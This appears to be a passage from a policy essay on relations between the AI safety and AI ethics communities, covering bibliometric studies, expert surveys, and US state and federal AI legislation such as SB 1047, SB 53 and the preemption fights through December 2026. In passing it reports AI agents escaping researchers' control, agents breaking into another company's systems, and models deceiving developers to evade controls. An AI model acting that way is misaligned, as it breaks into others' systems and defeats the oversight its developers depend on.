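| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
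|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The first two columns of percentages are very close. Even if the labels meant nothing, a few prolific people would be on most of the paths between the two groups, because they are on most paths between any two people. The real network's connectivity falls by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 for the network with shuffled labels and 59 for the rewired one. These figures don't support Roytburg and Miller's statement that connectivity drops far faster in the real network than in the randomised ones.

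The share of the top 1% of authors falls from 58.0% to zero after 100 removals. It also falls to zero in both randomised networks, probably because nobody from the original top 1% is left by then.

As Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors, the share of links within one community rose from 83.1% to as much as 90.7%. This simpler result is better evidence that those authors matter. Without them, the fields would be noticeably more separate, though nearly one link in ten would still connect the two.

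### What counted as safety

These results also depend on the labels. The instructions to Gemini allowed one label per paper and put AI governance under ethics and interpretability under safety. A proposal for a treaty against superintelligence could therefore count as ethics, and a method for making a chatbot less abusive could count as safety, since the instructions gave almost exactly that as their example of a safety paper. The labels reflect a paper's method at least as much as the harm its authors worry about. Some links between "safety" and "ethics" may therefore join people with the same priorities, and some links within "safety" may join people who disagree about extinction.

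Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of Gemini's decisions by hand and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two human readers. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But 0.925 is exactly 111 out of 120, and they give 111 as the number of examples, so the figure appears to be the plain share of matching answers, which is normally higher than kappa. The readers agreed with Gemini about as often as with each other, which is reassuring. However, all 120 papers came from general machine-learning and language conferences, and none from FAccT or AIES.

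The choice of conferences also shaped the network. A third of the final papers came from the main archive of computational linguistics, and about a fifth from FAccT and AIES. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals, workshops and company reports, so much of the work that people in AI safety consider important is missing.

The study appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference whose mission includes both safety and ethics. It notes that even the conference's call for papers puts the two in separate tracks. It recommends joint tracks with reviewers from both fields, and tests that a model can pass only by being both fair and hard to jailbreak. It argues that the obstacles to cooperation are more social than intellectual, because the fields' topics overlap a good deal.

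### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers contain. They published their study in March 2026 and revised it substantially in October. For the revised version, a language model read 3,555 papers and scored each from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. High or low scores on the two scales give four modes:

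- **Disengagement** (low on both): the paper hardly mentions the other field. This covers 3,392 papers, or 95.4%.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence** (low engagement, high integration): the paper makes room for both fields' concerns but doesn't go into their disagreements. A guide to testing might put bias tests and weapons tests side by side, for instance. There are 72 such papers.
- **Critical bridging** (high on both): the paper examines the disagreements and looks for problems the fields can work on together, while accepting that some disputes will remain. There are 59.
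- **Radical confrontation** (high engagement, low integration): the paper argues against the other field without trying to connect their concerns. There are 32.

Only 163 papers in eight years of argument were anything other than disengaged, and the two fields differ in how they fill the three smaller groups:

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 | 48 |
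| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 |

More than a third of the ethics papers in the table are confrontational, compared with about one in fifteen of the safety papers. Häggström had the same impression after he looked for calls to step back and found nearly all of them on the ethics side.

This doesn't show that safety researchers are friendlier. A safety researcher who thinks bias is unimportant can leave it out, and the paper will count as disengaged. Present-harm researchers who believe the safety side has captured governments and funders have a reason to attack it in print. The publications also differ, since FAccT and AIES accept critical essays about AI and power, whereas much of the safety collection is technical papers from laboratories.

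Safety papers also include a larger share of topics from the other field than ethics papers do. Among disengaged papers, 28% of the topics in safety papers came from ethics, while 17% of the topics in ethics papers came from safety. Among bridging papers, the shares were 61% and 39%. The shares in confrontational papers were nearly as high as in bridging papers, which makes sense because critics have to discuss the work they criticise.

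An earlier part of the study, based on titles and abstracts, found that the average safety paper became more similar to ethics papers over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may be partly because researchers use the same AI tools to polish their writing.

### Where the papers meet

Papers that engage with the other field mostly do so on questions about values and governance, such as which values a system should serve and who should oversee it. They seldom engage on engineering questions, such as how to keep a system reliable when it receives unusual inputs or is attacked.

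The same pattern appears within single topics. Across the three engaged groups, 42% to 50% of papers treat discrimination as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% of engaged papers include work on fairness methods, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. On transparency, papers that engage with the other field are more likely to criticize automated decisions that nobody can explain, and less likely to present ways of explaining them. None of these differences is individually statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

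This is probably because people who write about relations between two fields tend to write essays and policy papers, while engineers who build a better bias test rarely need to mention superintelligence. The two communities could therefore agree on much about regulation even if they do little joint work on robustness. But without that work, few people know how one side's technical fixes affect the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of filters for toxic language, which researchers have found can bias a model against marginalised groups. They recommend systematic research on such conflicts.

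The two fields also use the same words for different work. Ethics researchers who study explanations usually want something a rejected applicant can understand and act on, while safety researchers want to see inside a model so they can monitor and control it. Researchers in both fields worry that benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies report their models' scores, are poor. About three-quarters of the engaged papers from each field discuss whether such evidence justifies the claims people make from it, which is the widest agreement in the study. This matters for third-party audits, because requiring audits by law achieves little if nobody knows what the tests measure.

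Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to record every position that the 163 engaged papers took on a particular risk or safeguard. Of 1,254 positions, 71% were in favour, meaning that the paper took the risk seriously or supported the safeguard, and another 26% were in favour with conditions. Only 1.4%, about 17 positions, were against. That is surprisingly low, because 32 of the papers were confrontational and the researchers had instructed the model to include criticism of the other side's priorities. Nobody checked these codes independently, and a model may detect support more reliably than rejection. If the figure is roughly right, the confrontational papers mostly object to the other community's account of AI and to its priorities, and seldom deny that a particular harm is real.

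Of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side, 13 argue that public overseers need expertise and enforceable powers. On the ethics side, 7 of the 26 confrontational papers discuss public oversight, but only 1 of the 21 bridging papers does. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the idea that people can support the same oversight while disliking each other's work. They also suggest that the academics friendliest to the other community are not always the most useful allies for passing a bill.

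### How much silence there is

Under the classifier instructions behind the 95.4% figure, using the other field's topics or methods did not by itself count as engagement. A paper about discrimination in a model trained with alignment techniques therefore gets the lowest score unless it addresses safety as a field. This rule is sensible for a study of how the fields relate. But most papers in any science ignore most neighbouring sciences, so a paper that ignores the other field isn't necessarily hostile to it, or even unhelpful.

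The safety collection also includes many papers with no obvious reason to discuss ethics, such as one on a faster way to generate images and another on learning rates, a technical setting in training. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled the collection partly from the output of 35 laboratories and organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Such papers increase the disengaged share but are not evidence of a quarrel between the communities. The collection also leaves out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety", where links between the communities are most likely, and social media and LessWrong, where much of the hostility would be.

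To check the classifier, a person independently scored 272 papers. The final kappa was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. With such lopsided categories, however, even good agreement leaves room for error. Suppose two readers each call 95% of papers disengaged and 5% engaged. By chance alone, they would agree on:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

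If they actually agree on 97% of papers, kappa is:

(0.97 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.68

They would still disagree on 3% of papers, or about 107 in a collection of 3,555, which is not far below the 163 papers in the three small groups combined. The calculation simplifies the real scoring, but it shows why the conclusion that most papers are disengaged is much more reliable than the exact number of bridging or confrontational ones.

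Neither study followed advocates, officials or campaigners. Signing a letter in support of an audit bill takes an afternoon, while writing a paper together takes months and requires agreement about methods, evidence and research questions. Stix and Maas proposed incompletely theorized agreements for people who could not share a theory, so their proposal already assumes a low rate of joint papers. The separation could still do some harm, since people who never work together may not know whom to contact when a legislator asks for amendments.

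Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, but they acknowledge that it might weaken AI governance in some cases, where confrontation or disengagement might be more useful.

### Why experts disagree

A research fellow in Cambridge surveyed 111 AI experts and published the results in 2025. The experts' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

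The survey suggested that unfamiliarity explains some of the disagreement. Sixty-three percent of participants did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the literature were more worried. Only 15% of participants familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

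The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. In a small test of the explanation within the survey, participants read a short text about AI risk and then answered some of the questions again, and their opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading cannot teach someone a field, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the text would probably have had a clearer effect.

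More than three-quarters of the survey participants thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work wastes time. About one in ten of the people invited replied, and those interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. The survey also provides little evidence about the present-harm community, since its questions were about advanced AI, not discrimination or surveillance. One participant wrote that the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically. Someone with that view could see AI as a mere tool and still want stricter laws than many people who fear losing control of it.

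### Scattered worries

A much larger study covered both kinds of harm. Between September and November 2025, researchers led from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI misalignment. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. 214 experts completed all three rounds, and the researchers published the results in June 2026.

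When each expert had to name three top concerns, no risk attracted even 30% of them:

| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The most popular concern was picked only about twice as often as it would have been if everyone had chosen three of the 24 risks at random, which would have given each risk 12.5%. Among the top five, concentrated power is a standard concern of present-harm researchers, dangerous capabilities are a standard concern of existential-risk researchers, and the other three fall somewhere between, so the list doesn't match either community's agenda.

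The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, fall far short of extinction. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. If they took practical, affordable precautions, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power.

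These probabilities may be too high. Experts estimated only the risks they specialised in, and people often choose a speciality because it worries them. Some volunteered for the study or were recommended by colleagues. Domain experts also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a good record. The list of top concerns avoids the first problem, since everyone chose from all 24 risks.

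The experts agreed much more on who should deal with the risks. For nearly every risk, they assigned high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the public were the most exposed to harm but should bear much less responsibility for preventing it. This pattern held for social harms as well as for weapons and misalignment, so experts with quite different worries would support a shared demand aimed at large developers. The study did not cover which rules would work.

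## State AI laws and the alliance against preemption, 2024–2026

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to make developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. The fight over that bill, and then over whether Congress should let states pass such laws, became the biggest practical test of cooperation between the two communities.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused by a weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure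 or an AI system acting with little human oversight. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them.

None of this dealt with discrimination. The bill did include protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster that would let universities and start-ups do AI research without depending on the largest companies.

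California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and three sponsored SB 1047. The first was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement. The second was Encode Justice, a youth organisation that grew out of a 2020 campaign against a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. The third was Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on poverty and corporate power. Hinton, Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also supported the bill.

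OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mozilla, which campaigns on privacy and AI's effects on society, worried about how the bill would affect open-source developers. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected that it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs.

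Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The second objection is close to the present-harm community's case for regulating uses of AI. But AB 2930, a California bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, had died in the legislature a month earlier, and the veto did not revive it.

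Wiener then introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which drew on advice from a working group Newsom had convened (Office of Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill also relied more on transparency and less on liability than SB 1047 had. The bills called for developers to publish their plans for assessing risks and securing their models. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Arnold and Toner had listed disclosure among the measures both communities could accept.

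### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, before either law had passed, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. They were attempting preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around this rule by requiring states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted federal broadband grants.

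The moratorium drew broad opposition. Child-safety groups, unions and civil-rights organisations campaigned against it, and so did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups worried about catastrophe. State attorneys general from both parties objected, as did Republican governors and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

Each group in the alliance had a state law to protect or hoped to pass one. Civil-rights groups had Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the existential-risk community had the frontier AI bills in California and New York, and musicians had a Tennessee law against imitating their voices. They didn't need to agree on what the problem with AI was, or even on which state laws were good. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement, and it was unusually easy to reach because a single vote could give every group what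 it wanted.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions for child safety and performers' rights, but abandoned it after critics argued that the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The House had already passed it, but the alliance had left almost no senator willing to defend it. The margin still overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once the deal collapsed.

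Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described the new campaign in *The Night Before Preemption*. It included at least three initiatives in Congress and a leaked draft executive order, which Leicht interpreted as a way to push Congress to act. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to spend $10 million in three weeks. News then emerged of a rival fund for candidates who supported AI safety.

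Supporters of preemption had hoped to pass it as part of the annual defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, so companies that wanted certainty still needed Congress to pass a law.

### The Great American AI Act

The next proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, offered something in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft on 4 June 2026 and invited comments before introducing a formal bill (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

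Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the leading companies would face audits twice a year. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the draft would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a basis in law, and that it borrows from other bipartisan bills on subjects such as whistleblowers, fraud and cybersecurity.

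In return, the draft House bill would bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. DLA Piper thought this could override state laws including three on frontier developers.

The federal rules were similar to the state rules they would replace. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compared them in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident even if it had not yet harmed anyone, which is useful for learning from near misses. But unlike the state laws, the draft did not include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in its definition, an omission that matters a good deal to people worried about loss of control.

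The word "development" mattered a lot to the present-harm community. A rule that employers must let rejected applicants appeal is about use, so it would probably have survived. A rule that vendors must check their training data for bias, or one that they must train chatbots not to encourage suicide, is about development at least as much as use. Companies could have argued in court that the federal law overrode both of these, and a three-year ban might have expired before the courts settled the question.

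House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Tech Times reported that labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, so the safety half of the bargain was also uncertain.

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk also opposed the draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed out that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless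 Congress narrowed its preemption.

ARI went further and ran advertisements against Trahan. The month after the draft's release, Leicht complained in *The Flood* that the campaign ignored the safety rules and linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

That advertisement treated the draft bill as if all it did was override state laws, which is how many members of the alliance saw it. A child-safety group had little reason to care about the bill's twice-yearly audits for loss of control. But ARI also campaigns on frontier safety, and voters who relied on its advertisements would not have learned that the bill contained anything ARI might want.

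### The bargain Leicht wanted

Leicht had been arguing for such a trade since the previous autumn. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he proposed that the existential-risk community accept fairly broad preemption in exchange for strong federal rules limited to frontier models. Those rules would have to go beyond writing SB 53 into federal law and might include testing before release.

He reasons that a broad alliance can block a law more easily than it can pass one. A ten-year moratorium threatened policies that every member wanted, so they could all oppose it. A new law has to contain particular rules, and the members want different ones. A union worried about jobs has no obvious reason to use its influence to push for tests for dangerous models when it could support a bill about jobs instead.

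Leicht also doubted that the existential-risk community could attach its own clauses to bills about child safety or work. Sponsors often cut clauses in the final negotiations to win over a reluctant colleague or calm an industry. Leicht thought frontier rules would be cut first, because voters cared less about them. The community's allies would then have to choose between defending someone else's clause and passing the rest of the bill, and he saw little reason to expect them to defend it.

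He thought growing public concern about AI would make this worse by strengthening groups that campaign on jobs and children, leaving the existential-risk community as a junior partner. He expected the community to gain ground on its old opponents, the "accelerationists", while the argument between them became less important. He therefore thought the two sides should make a deal before others took over the subject.

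In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht recalls that most people he spoke to at The Curve, a 2025 conference in Berkeley, would have put the preemption deal into law if they could. But many had been on opposite sides over SB 1047 and did not trust each other to keep a bargain. The conference brought together AI researchers, company staff and policy specialists, and it is much easier to trade away state employment laws when the unions that depend on them are absent.

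The deal's main weakness as a proposal for cooperation is that the existential-risk community would have gained federal rules in exchange for state laws that present-harm groups would have lost. Leicht even wanted the safety side to leave the usual clauses on present harms out of the bill, since they would make the trade less attractive to industry. He suggested that organisations tied to the alliance could voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. A civil-rights group that read this advice would have good reason to wonder what its allies were telling those offices.

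Leicht did not think preemption was good in itself, and he conceded that the June draft would probably have failed anyway. By July he was more worried about the example ARI had set. A politician who cared about frontier safety but disagreed with the alliance about privacy or copyright might conclude that making an offer would only bring attack ads. He wanted a wider range of safety organisations, so that one could negotiate with Republicans or business-friendly Democrats while another worked with unions.

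Leicht thought campaign spending had the same problem. Public First (the safety side's fund) and Leading the Future both spent heavily on a Democratic congressional primary in New York. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had championed the RAISE Act in the state legislature. He lost despite about $19 million in support. Leicht thought other candidates mainly learned from the fight to avoid the subject of AI.

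### The case for waiting

According to Leicht, the alliance answered that waiting would strengthen its bargaining position. It expected states to keep passing laws and the public to become more worried about AI, so companies would have to offer more for preemption each year. Accepting a weak deal early would give up that advantage and might convince Congress that it had dealt with the problem.

Supporters of the broad alliance also thought that Democrats would lead any regulation of technology, and that no Democrat could assemble a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. They saw the alliance as the only realistic way to pass any rules, including those for frontier AI, because a narrower group might agree more easily but lack the votes.

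Blocking the June draft meant losing regular federal audits and a firmer basis for the testing centre, but it left some rules in place. SB 53 already applied to the largest developers, wherever in America they were based, because they do business in California. By September the alliance had made its condition explicit in a letter to the Senate from ARI (2026) and others, which asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

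Waiting is risky if AI becomes dangerous faster than politics improves, which should especially trouble people who expect superintelligence within a few years. People who expect slower change, and mainly want to protect state laws on discrimination, can be patient. Although both communities refused the same bill, they therefore had different reasons to wait and different amounts to lose by waiting.

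### From one broad bill to a narrower one

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the June draft as a separate bill (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that liked the bill, it would override state laws only on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. FAI described this as an answer to criticism of the June draft.

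This removed most of the danger of preemption for people worried about biased hiring software. But preemption still threatened the main parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the existential-risk community now had more to lose from it than the present-harm community did. If the two groups had been allied only because each feared for its own state laws, the alliance might have split at that point.

A few organisations outside the alliance's core welcomed the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, said the bill would create a market of verifiers accountable for real results. The Alliance for a Better Future called the bill one of the strongest federal efforts so far.

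But Congress did not act on it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

The terms on offer could get worse with time as well as better. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it might make dangerous releases even harder to prevent. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats also feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and the new Congress in January.

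### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December there were three serious federal proposals on frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

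| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |
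| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though the two are still talking. A bill can therefore lose its Republican support as it becomes more acceptable to the alliance.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for every release of an advanced model. In September, Schiff had called for legislation after reports that researchers had lost control of groups of AI agents (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He particularly liked the idea of independent monitors working inside the companies. Licensing gives the government the firmest control over release, but it revives the worry that only the largest companies could afford to comply.

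The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest on loss of control. Government staff would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the tests would cover agents that a company runs only on its own computers. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

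That liability rule might occasionally help with present harms. If an AI agent running a company's recruitment rejected women though nobody intended it to, a lawyer could argue that the rejections were unintended actions against those women. A court might disagree, and the rule would not cover hiring software built on models too small to fall under the bill.

Otherwise, the three proposals do little to address discrimination or misinformation directly. Hashim and colleagues' comparison describes no duty in any of them to test for bias or label synthetic media. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a response to threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security. Schiff wrote that Congress had failed to stop foreign interference online, but he gave this failure as a reason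 to act on frontier AI.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Lori Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition would exclude a present-day harm such as a hiring tool turning away 100,000 women over ten years, because the harm would come from 100,000 separate decisions. The June draft had no single-incident condition, so the July text was further from covering the slow, accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes.

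The December proposals help the present-harm community mainly by letting states keep acting. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. This is useful in Colorado or California, but it does nothing for a job applicant in a state that has passed no law. It also leaves the Justice Department free to keep challenging state laws in court.

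### Better terms and no federal law

The terms of the federal proposals improved, as the alliance had predicted. In June, the alliance faced a three-year ban on many state laws. Six months later, all three main proposals left stronger state laws in place and gave the government power to stop a dangerous model. The industry still wanted a single national rulebook, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described a preemption fight that technology companies had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut.

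It is less clear how much of this the alliance achieved. Its opposition to the June draft probably explains why the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption so soon afterwards. But that summer OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's systems, and in November Democrats won control of Congress. Bullock traces the change in Washington's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. The alliance was right to expect better offers, but they came partly because of luck and alarming news.

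Leicht's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2025 he wrote that neither warning incidents nor movement-building would be enough to bring frontier rules. After a year of both, Congress had three substantial frontier proposals. He also expected present harms to crowd frontier safety out of legislation, but the December proposals focus on frontier safety and leave most present harms to the states. On this evidence, being part of a broad alliance did not make the existential-risk community a junior partner.

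He was right about the bargain itself. The alliance refused when Trahan and Obernolte offered frontier rules in exchange for giving up state laws. The December proposals don't show that it could have accepted that trade, because under them no member would give up a state law. Leaving out the trade made agreement easier, but it also removed industry's reason to support a deal.

None of the three proposals is law. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Even if Congress passed that act in January 2027, most of its rules would not apply until about July 2028, 18 months later. The emergency power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately.

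So far the alliance has the stronger argument about terms, but Leicht's doubt about whether it can pass a law remains unanswered. A federal frontier law that kept stronger state laws in force would largely refute him. If Congress is still deadlocked in 2028, losing the audits in the June draft will seem more serious, particularly to people who thought there was little time. A civil-rights group whose state law survived because of the deadlock could reasonably call the same result a success.

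## Joint demands and renewed disputes, October 2025 to December 2026

The alliance against preemption agreed most easily on what Congress should not do. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute was looking for positive demands that an even wider range of people could support. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the institute published a statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

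The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and a papal adviser among the signatories. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

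The new statement made a demand, which the 2023 statement on extinction had not. It didn't name a danger, so people could sign it for quite different reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell mentioned human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that companies want AI to imitate people, groom children and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". This is the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind, except that the demand was still vague. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

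A legislator who wanted to enact the statement would have to decide who judges whether scientists agree and how to measure public support. A harder decision would be how far a company may go before its research counts as developing superintelligence, since a ban on only the finished system would come too late.

The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing, largely unregulated path. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which counts everyone who was undecided or wanted slightly more regulation as an opponent of the race. The 64% figure is a better measure, and it is still a large majority.

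### Thirty-three principles

A ban on superintelligence does not help someone whom a biased program has turned down for a job. The institute's next project covered many more subjects. In January 2026 about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans (Nguyen, 2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, The Verge). They included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, allies of Bernie Sanders and supporters of Donald Trump. None of them knew in advance who else was coming.

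Much of the drafting was done before the New Orleans meeting. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes several earlier workshops and says the coalition went to New Orleans to ratify the text. The Future of Life Institute's programme for the meeting contains a version very close to the final one. According to Nguyen, 94% of those present approved even the least popular position. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but people who strongly disagreed with the institute were unlikely to be invited or to attend.

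The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to use their size and money to take over such events. The civil-society groups that protested about the Bletchley summit had said much the same. They had also objected to organisers choosing which groups to hear, but in New Orleans the institute still chose whom to invite, and it also wrote the preamble.

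The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles in five themes:

| Theme | Principles | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Superintelligence, off-switches, independent oversight |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | Monopolies, bailouts, sharing the benefits of AI |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Children, addictive chatbots, labels on AI content |
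| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Privacy, free speech, no legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability, safety standards, criminal penalties |

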